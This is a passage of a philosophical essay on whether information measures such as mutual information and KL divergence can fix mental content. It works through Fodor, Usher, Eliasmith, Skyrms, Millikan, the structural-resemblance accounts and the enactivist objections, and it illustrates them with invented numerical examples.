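- it is a law that horses cause the state;
- anything else that causes the state does so only because horses do, and not the other way round;
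- this dependence holds at a single time, whichever connection came first.

Cows on dark nights cause the state only because horses cause it and such cows look like horses. Fodor reasoned that if horses no longer caused the state, the cows would not either, but if the cows stopped causing it, horses still would. So the state means *horse*, and the person is wrong about the cow even if cows turn up more often than horses.

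The condition about time rules out some unwanted contents. Pavlov's dogs salivated at a bell only because they had first salivated at food, but their saliva didn't mean *food*. So it isn't enough for one connection to have grown out of another.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several objections. A well-placed electrode could cause the state whether or not horses do, which the theory doesn't allow for. The distance problem also returns. Suppose horses cause the state through a single retinal pattern. If horses changed their appearance, they would no longer cause the state, but the pattern still would. The connection with horses therefore depends on the connection with the pattern, and not the reverse, so the theory implies that the state is about the pattern. If there are many patterns, there may be no single connection on which all the others depend, and then the theory gives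 the state no content.

Perfect look-alikes are another problem. Before chemists could distinguish jadeite from nephrite, people called both minerals jade. Anything that stopped jadeite from causing the thought of jade would also have stopped nephrite, and vice versa, so each causal link depended on the other.

The most serious objection is that the theory may assume what it sets out to explain. On this theory, cows on dark nights cause the state *only* because horses do. The obvious explanation, that people mistake the cows for horses, already assumes that the state means *horse*. A shared appearance would explain the connection without mentioning meaning, but it wouldn't make the dependence one-way. If the brain stopped responding to that appearance, neither cows on dark nights nor horses seen in the same conditions would cause the state.

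Even if Fodor could answer these objections, his theory would not show that covariation settles content. On his theory, content depends on what would happen if a causal law failed, and the frequencies in the table would be the same whichever law depended on the other.

### What covariation can still do

The best-known replies therefore don't refute Kirchhoff and Robertson's third premise. Even a complete list of the conditions that a state covaries with can be compatible with several contents. The state could still have one of these contents, because its history, function or use might determine which. But these may not be enough. In a discussion of *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Egan commented that neither informational nor teleological theories yield contents as fine-grained as those we normally attribute to mental states.

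It is also uncertain whether a state has to covary with what it represents. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, argues that we can't rule out that objects have no colours. If they have none, our experiences of colour are all mistaken in the same consistent way, and there are no colours for them to covary with. Philosophers who think that objects are coloured won't be persuaded, but a theory of content perhaps shouldn't have to rule this possibility out.

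Covariation is still among the best evidence about content, especially when researchers vary the conditions deliberately. Baker and colleagues describe studies in which frogs reportedly treated cardboard cut-outs as prey if the cut-outs were shaped and moved roughly like worms. This suggests that the frogs detect prey by features that worms and cut-outs share, which rules out a detector that depends on smell or taste. Ignoring the cardboard would have been evidence that the frogs also use some feature the cut-outs lack. The result doesn't determine whether the frog's state means *worm*, *food* or *small moving thing*, but all three interpretations have to be consistent with it.

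## Can a more refined information measure single out one content?

A state usually covaries with many conditions, so covariation alone doesn't settle which of them it represents. Some theorists hold that it represents the condition with which it has the closest statistical connection. Others treat all the information it carries about these conditions as its content.

### Usher's two comparisons

In *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001), the psychologist Marius Usher proposed that a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it, even if something else caused it on a particular occasion. Artiga and Sebastián summarise the theory in two conditions. A state R represents a class S if

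1. P(R|S) > P(R|S′) for every other class S′
2. P(S|R) > P(S|R′) for every other state R′

Take someone who looks out at a field 1,000 times and has two brain states, A and B, that respond to animals. The numbers are invented:

| | Horse | Cow | No animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 160 | 40 | 0 |
| State B | 20 | 140 | 0 |
| Neither state | 20 | 20 | 600 |

State A occurs for 80% of horses and 20% of cows, so the first comparison favors horses. The second does too, because the probability of a horse is 160/200 = 0.8 given A but 20/160 = 0.125 given B. State A therefore represents horses, and the 40 occasions when a cow causes it are errors. By the same reasoning, B represents cows, and the 20 occasions when a horse causes it are errors.

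The two conditions come from the mutual information of a single pair, log [P(R|S)/P(R)], whose average over all pairs is the mutual information used in earlier sections. For state A, the single-pair value is 1.386 nats with horses and zero with cows. P(R) is the same for both animals, so only P(R|S) affects the comparison.

The theory also allows a state to be wrong more often than it is right. Suppose 1,000 glances include only 20 horses and 380 cows, and the states respond to each animal at the same rates as before. State A then occurs for 16 horses and 76 cows, so it is wrong 83% of the time. It still represents horses, because 0.8 is more than 0.2, and a horse is still more probable given A (0.17) than given B (0.007). Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, mentions a vulnerable animal whose "danger" state produces many false alarms. The theory handles such cases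 because it compares conditional probabilities instead of counting how often each thing causes the state.

This also answers part of Artiga and Sebastián's objection that killing some bees could change what a predator's state represents. The first condition doesn't depend on how common bees are. Making bees rarer lowers P(bee|R) for every state, but the order of the states stays the same if the other insects keep their proportions. The case is still a problem because bees and the droneflies that mimic them trigger the state equally often, so they tie in the first comparison. Artiga and Sebastián add that bees might evolve to look less like typical bees. Droneflies would then trigger the state more reliably, and the theory would rule out the natural answer that the state represents bees.

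Usher regards errors as a normal result of noise in the brain, so he doesn't need to say what a state's function is or when learning ended. For him, content depends on how the state responds now. He describes an experiment in which Freedman and colleagues trained monkeys to sort pictures of cats and dogs, then changed the task. Some neurons that had responded to cats came to respond to animals with long legs. On Usher's theory, these neurons now represent long-legged animals, even though they had long responded to cats.

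The prism glasses from the last section show the drawback. If only present responses count, a state that used to occur with objects on the right represents the left as soon as the glasses are on, so the wearer's visual system makes no mistake. Counting the state as wrong requires including occasions without the glasses, but Usher's two conditions don't specify which occasions to include. He notes that researchers in practice assume a "neutral context", in which circumstances that favour one candidate balance those that favour another.

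### The strongest dependence under all conditions

Eliasmith (2005) gives a related theory for neurons in *Neurosemantics and Categories*. He separates a state's referent, the thing it is about, from its content, the properties it ascribes to that thing. The referent is the set of causes that has the highest statistical dependence with the neurons' responses "under all stimulus conditions". A cause must transfer energy to the neurons, which excludes coincidences such as a clock striking twelve in one city whenever someone goes to lunch in another.

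Eliasmith explains error by applying this rule twice. Someone's "dog" state depends most strongly on dogs over all conditions, but on one occasion it may depend most strongly on a cat. The state then misrepresents the cat by ascribing the properties of a dog to it. Eliasmith thinks representations are better or worse, rather than simply right or wrong. Anyone who remembers a black dog will eventually choose the wrong colour swatch if the swatches are similar enough, but it would be odd to conclude that they misrepresented the dog by calling it black.

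He measures dependence by mutual information. If this is the average over all occasions, it is sensitive to how common the animals are. For state A in the field example, the values in nats are:

| Candidate referent | 200 horses, 200 cows | 20 horses, 380 cows |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 0.242 | 0.030 |
| Cow | 0 | 0.043 |
| Horse or cow | 0.223 | 0.091 |

When the animals are equally common, "horse" ranks first. When horses are rare, "horse or cow" ranks first, in which case state A is never wrong.

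Eliasmith replies that a "dog" state can't refer to a cat because the "cat" state depends on cats more strongly. By the same reasoning, when horses are rare, state A can't refer to cows or to "horse or cow", because state B has far more mutual information with each (0.336 nats with cows and 0.328 with "horse or cow") than A does. That leaves horses as the referent of A. But the reply works only because the person has state B. Someone with the same state A but no separate state for cows would represent "horse or cow" with state A, although it still responds four times as readily to a horse as to a cow.

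The phrase "all stimulus conditions" doesn't settle the answer either, because it doesn't specify how much weight each condition gets. The answer here depends on whether horses and cows are weighted equally or in proportion to their numbers. Eliasmith suggests taking the conditions from other sciences, so that a change in distance, illumination or relative velocity counts as a change of conditions. He admits that it can be hard to tell a small change in the conditions from a small change in the object.

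### Who chooses the candidates?

Both theories compare candidates on a list, and the result can depend on what is on the list. Suppose that half of the 200 horses in the first table are large horses and half are ponies, and that state A occurs for 95 of the large horses and 65 of the ponies. If "large horse" is on the list, it beats "horse" on Usher's first condition, by 0.95 to 0.8. It also meets the second condition if state B is rare with large horses. State A then represents large horses, and its 65 occurrences with ponies are errors. Usher's first condition protects against the disjunction problem because the probability of A given "horse or cow" is an average of the probabilities for horses and cows, so it can't exceed the higher one. But the probability of A given "horse" is also an average over narrower classes, and nearly always one of those classes does better than the one we wanted.

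General concepts have the opposite problem. Suppose a third state occurs for 90% of horses and 85% of cows. The natural interpretation is that it represents farm animals. But "farm animal" fails the first condition because the state is less likely given a farm animal (0.875) than given a horse (0.9), and "horse" fails the second because state A is a better sign of a horse. The theory gives this state no content at all. Artiga and Sebastián make a similar point about metamers, which are different mixtures of light that the eye can't tell apart. A brain state that responds to two metamers should represent either one, but if it responds slightly more often to the first, the theory implies that it represents only the first.

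The second condition also prevents two states from representing the same thing. Artiga and Sebastián's example is a moving object that someone both sees and hears. Networks in the visual and auditory cortex may both follow its path, which would help the brain keep track of the object when it passes behind something. But if one network is a slightly better sign of the path, the other doesn't represent the path at all. The philosopher Robert Rupert proposed in 1999 that causes with roughly equal success rates could share a state, but then a predator that confuses bees with droneflies would have an accurate representation of "bee or dronefly".

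The distance problem also returns. Artiga and Sebastián consider neurons in a brain area that responds to faces. These neurons probably depend even more on activity in the thalamus, which relays sensory signals, than on faces. Eliasmith avoids the conclusion that they represent thalamic activity by excluding anything that his computational account of the nervous system already covers. Artiga and Sebastián reply that this excludes too little, because light and "face-looking things" are outside the nervous system, and too much, because some brain states do represent other states of the brain or body.

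Eliasmith openly takes some of the candidates from the sciences. If other neurons can extract an object's position x from a group of cells, they can also extract x². He holds that the cells represent position because position is a standard category in the sciences and "position squared" is not. This rule is sensible for a neuroscientist, but it relies on our categories, whereas the theory was supposed to explain what gives the cells their content. Usher compares an animal kind with "any other kind known by the network", which, read literally, presupposes that the network already represents kinds.

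Sober and colleagues suggest another way to choose between contents. They treat hypotheses about meaning as statistical models and compare them by the Akaike Information Criterion, which rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for each adjustable parameter. This can help an observer decide which hypothesis the evidence favours, but it doesn't show that the better score *makes* the state mean one thing instead of another.

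### Skyrms's list of changes

Another approach starts with communication between two agents. In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis described a game in which a sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Both gain if the act suits the state. Lewis began with cases such as Paul Revere's lantern code, "one if by land, two if by sea" (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, 2020, *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*).

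The philosopher Brian Skyrms showed that such codes can arise through evolution or simple learning, without any agreement or understanding. In a draft of *Signals*, Skyrms (2008) begins with two states, two signals and two acts. Swapping the signals for both players doesn't change their payoffs, so either code works equally well. In his models, the population still settles on one of the two from almost any starting point.

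In the published book, which appeared in 2010, the informational content of a signal is a list with one entry for each state of the world. Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, gives the entry for state S as

log [P(S|signal)/P(S)]

The amount of information in the signal is the average of these entries, weighted by the probabilities after the signal. This average is the KL divergence between the probabilities after the signal and those before it.

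Suppose that a horse and a cow are equally likely, and a signal changes their probabilities from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1. The list is ⟨0.588, −1.609⟩, and the amount is

0.9 × 0.588 + 0.1 × (−1.609) = 0.368 nats

A signal that changes the probabilities to 0.1 and 0.9 also carries 0.368 nats, but its list is ⟨−1.609, 0.588⟩. This difference between the lists is informative about animals only because the first place in each list is for horses and the second for cows. Someone who didn't know the order couldn't work out which signal made a horse more likely.

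The same limit applies to newer measures that give only an amount. Weinberger (2024), in *Towards a Theory of Pragmatic Information, with Applications*, defines the amount of meaning relevant to a decision as the KL divergence between the probabilities of states of the world before and after a message. The divergence measures how much a message changes those probabilities, but not in which direction.

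Skyrms himself notes that the amount of information in a signal does not guarantee successful communication. If the sender uses a different signal for each state and the receiver always responds with the wrong act, the signals carry the maximum amount of information about both the state and the act, but both players receive no payoff.

The list can also be applied to signals with several parts. Such a signal is compositional if the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of its parts. LaCroix (2025), in *Information and Meaning in the Evolution of Compositional Signals*, uses the standard measures from this literature to argue that syntax alone can't make signals compositional.

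### Can a signal be false?

Godfrey-Smith objects that a receiver needs to know how the world probably is, not how the probabilities have changed. Two signals can have the same list and call for different responses:

| | Leopard | Eagle | No predator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place, before the signal | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| First place, after the signal | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Second place, before the signal | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
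| Second place, after the signal | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

In both places, the signal doubles the probability of a leopard, halves the probability of an eagle and leaves the third state unchanged, so its list is ⟨0.693, −0.693, 0⟩. But a monkey might reasonably ignore a 20% chance of a leopard and run from a 60% chance.

Godfrey-Smith instead treats the probabilities after the signal as its content. A weather report of a 50% chance of rain then has content even if the chance was already 50%. The signal's error can also be measured, as the KL divergence D(truth‖signal), where "truth" gives the actual state probability 1 and "signal" is the distribution after the signal. This equals −log P(actual state|signal). The signal that makes a horse 90% probable and a cow 10% probable has an error of 0.105 nats if there is a horse and 2.303 nats if there is a cow.

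Skyrms says a signal contains misinformation if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises that of another state. Godfrey-Smith thinks this definition is too broad. In one of Skyrms's games, there are three equally likely states, and the sender uses the same signal for states 1 and 2. The signal raises the probability of each from 1/3 to 1/2. When the actual state is 1, it therefore also raises the probability of state 2, so Skyrms calls it a half-truth. The receiver then chooses an act that gives the sender a payoff of 10 and the receiver 8, but the receiver could have got 10 if it had known the exact state. Godfrey-Smith replies that the signal means "state 1 or 2", which is true, so the sender withholds detail without saying anything false.

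Skyrms's account has more trouble with propositional contents such as "there is a leopard". On his view, a signal has propositional content if it reduces the probability of some states to zero. An alarm call therefore means "there is a leopard" only if it never occurs without one. After a single false alarm, the probability of no leopard given the call is above zero, so the call no longer excludes that possibility. The call can therefore never mean "there is a leopard" and be false. This is the disjunction problem again, and *Propositional content in signalling systems* (Birch, 2014) argues that Skyrms's account doesn't escape it.

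Birch proposes that a signal's content depends on the information it would carry at the nearest stable pattern of signalling in which each state has its own signal, rather than on the information it actually carries. A call with occasional false alarms can then mean "leopard", because at that pattern it would occur only with leopards, and the false alarms count as errors. But identifying that pattern requires facts about the dynamics of evolution and a prior division of the world into states, and the call's present probabilities don't determine either.

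Isaac (2018) also treats content as a list of log probability ratios, but looks for a different source of error. Information theory usually assumes ergodicity, roughly that the frequencies in one long run of events match the underlying probabilities. Isaac argues that violations of this assumption could help explain misrepresentation. For example, if leopards leave a forest, a call might keep the content it had under the old frequencies and mislead under the new ones. One would then have to explain why the old frequencies determine the call's content. Isaac assumes that correlations give some events content about others, and asks only what that content is.

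### What keeps a signal in use

Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2018), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, distinguish informational content from functional content. Functional content concerns how far each state of the world helps to explain why senders and receivers keep using a signal. The two can come apart, as in this invented record of 1,000 days, where the receivers flee whenever they hear a call:

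| State | Days | Days with a call | Skyrms's entry (nats) | Gain from fleeing, per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopard | 50 | 40 | 1.78 | 100 |
| Moving shadow | 100 | 95 | 1.95 | −1 |
| Neither | 850 | 0 | −∞ | not applicable |

The call raises the probability of a shadow more than that of a leopard. After a call, a shadow is also more probable than a leopard, at 0.70, and it scores higher on Usher's first comparison, 0.95 to 0.8. But by fleeing, the receivers gain 4,000 units when the call is caused by leopards and lose only 95 when it is caused by shadows. They keep responding to the call because of the leopards, so its functional content concerns leopards, and the 95 calls made in response to shadows are false alarms.

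Godfrey-Smith had used the same idea to explain deception. A male vervet monkey may give a false alarm call to keep a rival away. This works only because other monkeys usually gain by responding to the call, and they would stop responding if false alarms became too common. Pain and Mann apply a similar sender-receiver analysis to the signals inside a predictive brain.

Functional content allows for frequent error and can favour leopards over shadows because it adds payoffs, which no information measure contains. It still needs a list of states. If leopards are the only large predators in the forest, "leopard" and "large predator" apply on the same 50 days with the same gains, so nothing in the table favours one over the other.

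### Compression

Martínez (2018), in *Representations are Rate-Distortion Sweet Spots*, argues that nobody needs a second kind of information to explain representation, because the theory founded by Claude Shannon is enough. He relies on a part of that theory that deals with compression. Let X be the state of the world and X̂ the state that the receiver acts on. A distortion measure gives the cost of each mismatch, and the rate-distortion function is

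R(D) = the smallest I(X;X̂) for which the average cost is at most D

Suppose a farmhand has to put out feed for an arriving animal, which is equally likely to be a horse, a pony, a cow or a calf, and someone at the gate can signal which it is. Confusing a horse with a pony, or a cow with a calf, gives a loss of 1, and any other mistake gives a loss of 10. With no signal, the farmhand might always prepare for a horse, for an average loss of 5.25. A one-bit signal that separates horses and ponies from cows and calves reduces the average loss to 0.5. A second bit, which identifies the exact animal, removes only the remaining 0.5. The sweet spot is one bit, because it provides most of the benefit and further detail is hardly worth the extra bit.

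This gives a reason for signals to divide the world in one way rather than another, and a measure of how bad each error is. Now suppose that the farmhand has to prepare a stall, so that size matters more than kind. If confusing a horse with a cow has a distortion of 1 and confusing a horse with a pony has a distortion of 10, the best one-bit signal separates horses and cows from ponies and calves. The animals are as common as before and the signal still carries one bit, but it groups them differently because the distortions have changed. Martínez can fairly reply that distortion measures belong to Shannon's theory, but their values come from what the receiver needs, so the theory uses the same kind of fact as functional content does. The calculation also takes the list of four animals as given.

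Martínez (2025), in *The information-processing perspective on representation*, makes the connection with purpose explicit by claiming that transmitting information is what representations are *for*. Some empirical evidence supports the importance of compression. Bates and Jacobs (2020), in *Efficient Data Compression in Perception and Perceptual Memory*, use rate-distortion theory to explain a range of experimental results on human perception and memory. D'Amato, Lancia and Pezzulo (2024), in *The geometry of efficient codes*, study how the rate-distortion trade-off distorts the internal representations of generative models.

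Such distortions make error harder to identify. When the farmhand puts out a horse's feed for a pony, the distortion is 1, yet no one-bit signal could have given a lower average distortion. We could call the signal a false report of a horse or a true report of "horse or pony". The rate and the distortion are the same on both interpretations.

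## What else could fix content, and is there content at all?

No information measure settles whether the farmhand's signal is a false report of a horse or a true report of "horse or pony". Some philosophers think the structure of a system's model determines what its states are about. Others think this depends on the needs of whatever uses the signal. Enactivists doubt that the states of a predictive brain are about anything.

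### Likeness in structure

A map of a university can show that the cricket pitch is nearer to one department than to another, because distances on the paper match distances on the ground. In 2016 the philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski argued that generative models represent in much the same way, except that causal and probabilistic relations take the place of distances. Facchin, in *Are generative models structural representations?*, sets out Gładziejewski's conditions. A state is a structural representation of a target if

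- its parts stand in the same pattern of relations as parts of the target;
- it guides the system's actions towards the target;
- it can do so without being in causal contact with the target;
- the system can detect when it is in error.

A hiker's map meets all of these conditions. The hiker can use it at home to plan a walk, and can later discover an error in it by finding that a bridge it shows does not exist.

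Pain and Mann illustrate the resemblance with a rat trained to press a lever for food. The rat's model resembles the world in its likelihoods if the rat expects the sights and touches that levers produce. It resembles the world in its dynamics if its variables for the lever and food influence each other as pressing and food do. It resembles the world in its priors if the rat expects working levers about as often as it meets them.

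On this answer, probabilities do only part of the representing, because the same probabilities can fit different causal structures. In the dog example, the joint probability of "in the pen" and "faint bark" is 0.14 whether one multiplies the prior by the likelihood (0.7 × 0.2) or the probability of the bark by the posterior (0.32 × 0.4375). The joint probabilities don't show that the dog causes the bark rather than the reverse, so a model also has to get the direction of causes right.

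Suppose, with invented numbers, that when the dog leaves its pen, the gate squeaks 90% of the time and the neighbour's cat runs away 50% of the time. A system has three states, A, B and C, and A leads to B with a probability of 0.9 and to C with a probability of 0.5. There are six ways to pair the states with the events. Only two preserve the direction of influence, because A has to be paired with the dog leaving. Of those two, only the one that pairs B with the squeak and C with the cat running away also matches the probabilities.

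Nobody could discover this by examining B alone, and if B stood for the cat, C would have to stand for the gate. Kiefer and Hohwy therefore regard content as holistic. The model as a whole resembles what it represents, and its parts get their contents jointly, from their places in the whole.

In perception, B will usually occur when the gate squeaks, because a model that predicts its input well has to respond to the causes of that input. But B can also occur when someone imagines the dog getting out. Kiefer and Hohwy point out that we can reason about imaginary places and find routes through them. They conclude that a structural representation primarily stands for a hypothetical situation, which perception then compares with the actual one. They therefore treat covariation as a symptom of content rather than its source.

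The most familiar objection is that likeness is too easy to find. If rain wets the street 90% of the time and delays the bus 50% of the time, the three states resemble the rain, the street and the bus just as well. Likeness is also symmetric, so the dog's behaviour resembles the system, but it doesn't represent the system. Kiefer and Hohwy answer, as Gładziejewski does, that the system has to exploit the likeness. If the dog's owner uses the three states to catch the dog and never to decide whether to take an umbrella, the states are about the dog. Requiring exploitation brings part of the functional answer into the structural one. On the definition that Facchin takes from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, the relations among the parts must affect the system's later processing, and what those relations correspond to must matter to the system's functions.

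Error is harder to accommodate. Suppose a system has the probabilities the wrong way round, 0.5 for B and 0.9 for C. Always choosing the closest likeness, or the mapping with the lowest KL divergence, would hide this mistake by swapping the contents of B and C. Something else, such as the predictions of squeaking that B sends to the system's hearing, has to keep B paired with the gate. Kiefer and Hohwy say that a model can misrepresent its target only if it resembles that target well enough overall to have content. How much resemblance is enough is an open question.

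Kiefer and Hohwy also say that internal functional roles in effect determine the contents of a model's parts. For example, a state means "it's raining" partly because the system moves from it to "the street is wet". Facchin objects that a state could have such a role whether or not the model resembled anything, which would make the resemblance redundant. Kiefer and Hohwy hold that inferences of this kind follow regularities in the world, so a system that makes them well will also resemble the world. That seems right, but it makes resemblance a sign that the model is accurate rather than the source of its content. An internal role alone also can't distinguish the gate from the wet street, because B has the same relations to A and C in both cases.

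### Is the likeness in the brain or only in the mathematics?

Gładziejewski argues for the likeness on the grounds that a generative model can be written as a Bayesian network, a graph in which nodes stand for variables and arrows for the dependences between them. Facchin accepts that such a graph mirrors its target. But a graph is a mathematical object, which can't cause movement, and a structural representation needs a physical vehicle that resembles its target. An ordinary computer can run a generative model with arbitrary symbols, and the arrangement of charges in its memory need not resemble what it models.

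Facchin thinks artificial neural networks count against structural resemblance, even though they look more like brains. A network that learns to recognise horses and then cows stores what it learns about both in the same connection weights. Each weight then corresponds to many things, whereas the structural theory requires a one-to-one match. Relaxing this requirement would bring back the disjunction problem, because a part that stood for both a horse and a cow would be wrong only when neither was there. A defender might leave out the weights and count only patterns of activity. Facchin replies that a network becomes more accurate by changing its weights, so on a structural theory the weights must be among the parts that resemble what the network represents.

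This reply is open to doubt. A printer can make a map more accurate by correcting the printing plate, but the plate isn't part of the map. Similarly, the weights may only cause one pattern of activity to lead to another. The connection between two patterns could then match a single connection in the world, even if it depends on thousands of weights that each help produce many other connections.

Facchin attributes this version to Kiefer and Hohwy and has other objections to it. The vehicle would be the brain's whole causal network, which is always in contact with the world, so it couldn't meet the condition about working without such contact. The causal connections would also be part of the representation, and he doesn't see how they could also be inferences the brain performs on it. He concludes that nobody has yet given a good argument that generative models are structural representations,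 but he doesn't claim that they aren't.

### What the user of a signal needs

On the functional answer, we find out what a signal is about by asking what must be true for its users to succeed. The best-known version is the philosopher Ruth Millikan's, which Pain and Mann apply to predictive brains. In this version, a sender and a receiver work together because each has a proper function, an effect for which some process of selection has preserved it. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts helped their owners reproduce by pumping blood. Learning can also give functions, as when the rat keeps pressing the lever because food followed earlier presses.

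If the receiver does better by acting on the signal than by ignoring it, some relation between the signal and the world must explain the receiver's success. The signal's *descriptive* content is the condition that has to hold for the receiver's response to succeed. The signal may also have *directive* content, which is the effect it has the function of bringing about.

A certain brain state occurs in the person by the window for 200 horses and for 50 cows on dark nights. Suppose that the person keeps horses and goes out with a halter whenever the state occurs, and that the habit has lasted because it often brings in a horse.

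| Candidate content | Times it holds when the state occurs | Times the person then brings in a horse |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 200 | 200 |
| Cow on a dark night | 50 | 0 |
| Horse or cow on a dark night | 250 | 200 |
| Horse-shaped pattern on the retina | 250 | 200 |

The last two conditions hold every time the state occurs, which is why they caused so much trouble for covariation theories. But that includes the 50 nights when the person comes back with an empty halter. Only the presence of a horse separates the successes from the failures. The state therefore means *horse*, and it is false on those 50 nights.

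Probabilities still help determine whether anyone keeps using a signal, but the signal's content depends on what makes its use succeed. If the state occurred too rarely with horses, going out with the halter would not be worth the trouble, and the habit would die out.

Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) widens the functional answer. His "task functions" are outputs that a system produces reliably in a range of circumstances and that evolution, learning or design has favoured. A system may produce them by exploiting a correlation, as animals do with alarm calls, or a similarity in structure, as a rat may do with the map-like cells in its hippocampus. Shea accepts both as sources of content and sees no need for one theory to cover every case.

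Some indeterminacy remains on any version. *Horse* and *large animal that accepts a halter* explain the past successes equally well if horses are the only such animals in the valley, just as payoffs could not distinguish "leopard" from "large predator". Philosophers who agree about an animal's history can also disagree about whether it made a mistake. When a frog snaps at a pellet, Millikan's theory implies that its visual state was false, because the frog needed food. The philosopher Karen Neander held that the state represents something small, dark and moving, because the frog's visual system has the function of responding to such things, so on her view the state was true.

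It is also unclear how far into the world the content of a predictive brain's representations reaches. Pain and Mann take the minimal function of a model to be reducing prediction error. They argue that this amounts to representing the world accurately, because a model that reduces its error over the long term also increases its mutual information with the world.

The example of the pen behind the barn shows that the two can differ. That system's average free energy is as low as it can be, and its estimate carries all the information about the dog that the bark does. Yet after a faint bark it is usually wrong about where the dog is. So it has done its job if its function is to reduce error, but not if its function is to locate the dog.

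### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroys his body in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a nearby dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends and seems to go back to writing philosophy. But it has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything, so on Millikan's theory its states have no functions and therefore no content. The theory implies that nothing in Swampman's head means *horse*, even when it sees a horse and reaches for a halter.

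Swampman, as a copy of Davidson, has the same priors and estimates, and therefore the same KL divergence between estimate and posterior. If Millikan is right, a system with beliefs and a system with none can therefore have the same KL divergence. The structural answer may imply that Swampman does have contents, since his generative model resembles the world exactly as well as Davidson's. That depends on what exploiting the resemblance involves. Swampman has contents from the start if the resemblance only has to help him act now, but he has none at first if exploiting it requires functions that come from history, as on Shea's definition.

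Many people find it hard to believe that Swampman isn't thinking about anything. Defenders of the functional answer reply that they are describing what content is in actual animals, just as chemists describe what water is, so their theory doesn't have to match our intuitions about impossible coincidences. They can add that Swampman would soon begin to learn and so acquire functions.

The first few minutes remain a difficulty, because Swampman would avoid trees exactly as well as Davidson. If Davidson's success depends on his having true beliefs about trees, it is odd that Swampman succeeds without any. The best answer may be that Davidson's history explains why he has a mechanism that fits the world so well, rather than why he avoids trees. Swampman's mechanism fits the world equally well, but by accident.

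### Minds without content

The enactivists Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin use the name "hard problem of content" for the task of explaining, in terms compatible with natural science, how anything comes to have conditions under which it is true or accurate. In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013) they argue that covariation can't explain this. A tree's rings covary with its age, but they are neither accurate nor inaccurate about it.

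Hutto and Myin don't think functions solve the problem either. They accept that evolution has shaped frogs to respond to prey, so that a frog's snap is directed at prey even when it hits a pellet. But they regard hitting the pellet as a failed catch, not a false belief. On their view, content arises only with language and social practices in which people correct one another.

Kirchhoff and Robertson take a similar approach to predictive processing. A KL divergence can still measure how well one of a system's distributions matches another, and a scientist might use it to describe how well an organism is adjusted to its surroundings. But on this view, it can't measure how false the organism's states are.

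A network that Simon Bovet designed to control robots gives the enactivists some support. Facchin examines it in *Predictive processing and anti-representationalism*. For each of a robot's senses and for its motors, the network compares the present state with the state it predicts from changes in the others. The difference is a prediction error, and the motors move the robot in ways that reduce it. The network learns by strengthening the connections between units that are active together.

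Bovet tested it on a problem that female crickets face. When a cricket turns towards a male's song, the scene sweeps across her eyes, which triggers a reflex that would turn her back. She has to predict the sweep to suppress the reflex. Bovet trained a robot whose battery level rose whenever it reached a light, which stood in for the song. He then increased the battery level that the robot's network expected, and the resulting errors drove the robot towards the light. When he added noise to the motors and removed the connections between the motors and vision, the robot zigzagged and often failed to reach the light. With the connections in place, it could predict the sweep, and it reached the light easily.

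This explanation involves sensors, motors and connections, but no state that is about the source. Facchin argues that, even by the standards of the structural theory, the network contains no representations of the world outside the robot. Its patterns of activity probably resemble something in the room, but the resemblance matters only if it serves a function. Bovet designed the parts of the network to track the robot's own sensors and motors, and said that the robot as a whole had no task. Each connection also stores many things at once.

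The verdict depends heavily on what Bovet intended. If another engineer had built an identical robot to find the source, its function would concern the source. Crickets have no engineer, but evolution may have favoured their mechanism because it leads them to mates.

Facchin answers that predictive processing gives brains only the function of reducing error in their input. As evidence, he notes that its supporters describe perceptual illusions as optimal, which they could hardly be if the brain's function were to track the world. He also mentions an old puzzle about why predictive animals don't shut themselves in dark rooms, where the input is easy to predict. The standard answer is that an animal's model predicts other kinds of input, so darkness would produce errors. It doesn't appeal to the obvious reason, that animals need to find mates.

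Neither point is decisive. An inference can make the best possible use of the evidence and still be false. And even if an animal leaves a dark room because its model predicts light, evolution may have favoured models that predict light because animals with them found mates.

### Does predictive processing lose its content if KL divergence doesn't suffice?

Kirchhoff and Robertson go from a claim about KL divergence to a non-representational view of predictive processing. To be valid, the argument needs another premise:

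1. KL divergence does not suffice for content.
2. Nothing else gives the states of a predictive system content.
3. So the states of a predictive system have no content.

Premise 1 is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow without premise 2. A letter's weight doesn't determine its meaning, but the letter still has one. If either the structural or the functional answer is right, premise 2 is false, and neither answer relies on a KL divergence to supply the content. Hutto and Myin's argument supports premise 2 because it targets functions as well as covariation. But if their argument succeeds, it establishes the conclusion without premise 1.

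Enactivists can also argue that scientists have no reason to posit content if they can explain everything without it. Before Kirchhoff and Robertson wrote, Kiefer and Hohwy had answered an argument of this kind in reply to Hutto and the philosopher Nicoletta Orlandi. Orlandi holds that priors are merely biases that incline the visual system towards certain results. She thinks the statistics of natural scenes can explain why an image on the retina leads someone to see a single contour, since a single contour is the most likely cause of that image.

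Kiefer and Hohwy object that this is "precisely half the relevant explanatory story". The brain has no direct access to the causes of the image, so one cause being the most likely doesn't explain how the brain arrives at it. They argue that the brain does so because it has learned a model with the same structure as those causes. They add that without the idea of representation, it would be hard even to state a main achievement of machine learning, that networks can learn useful representations without labelled examples.

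This is a good reply to anyone who describes only the environment. It works less well against someone who also describes what happens inside the system, as Facchin does with Bovet's robot. Such an account includes all the causes and leaves out only the claim that some of them are accurate or inaccurate.

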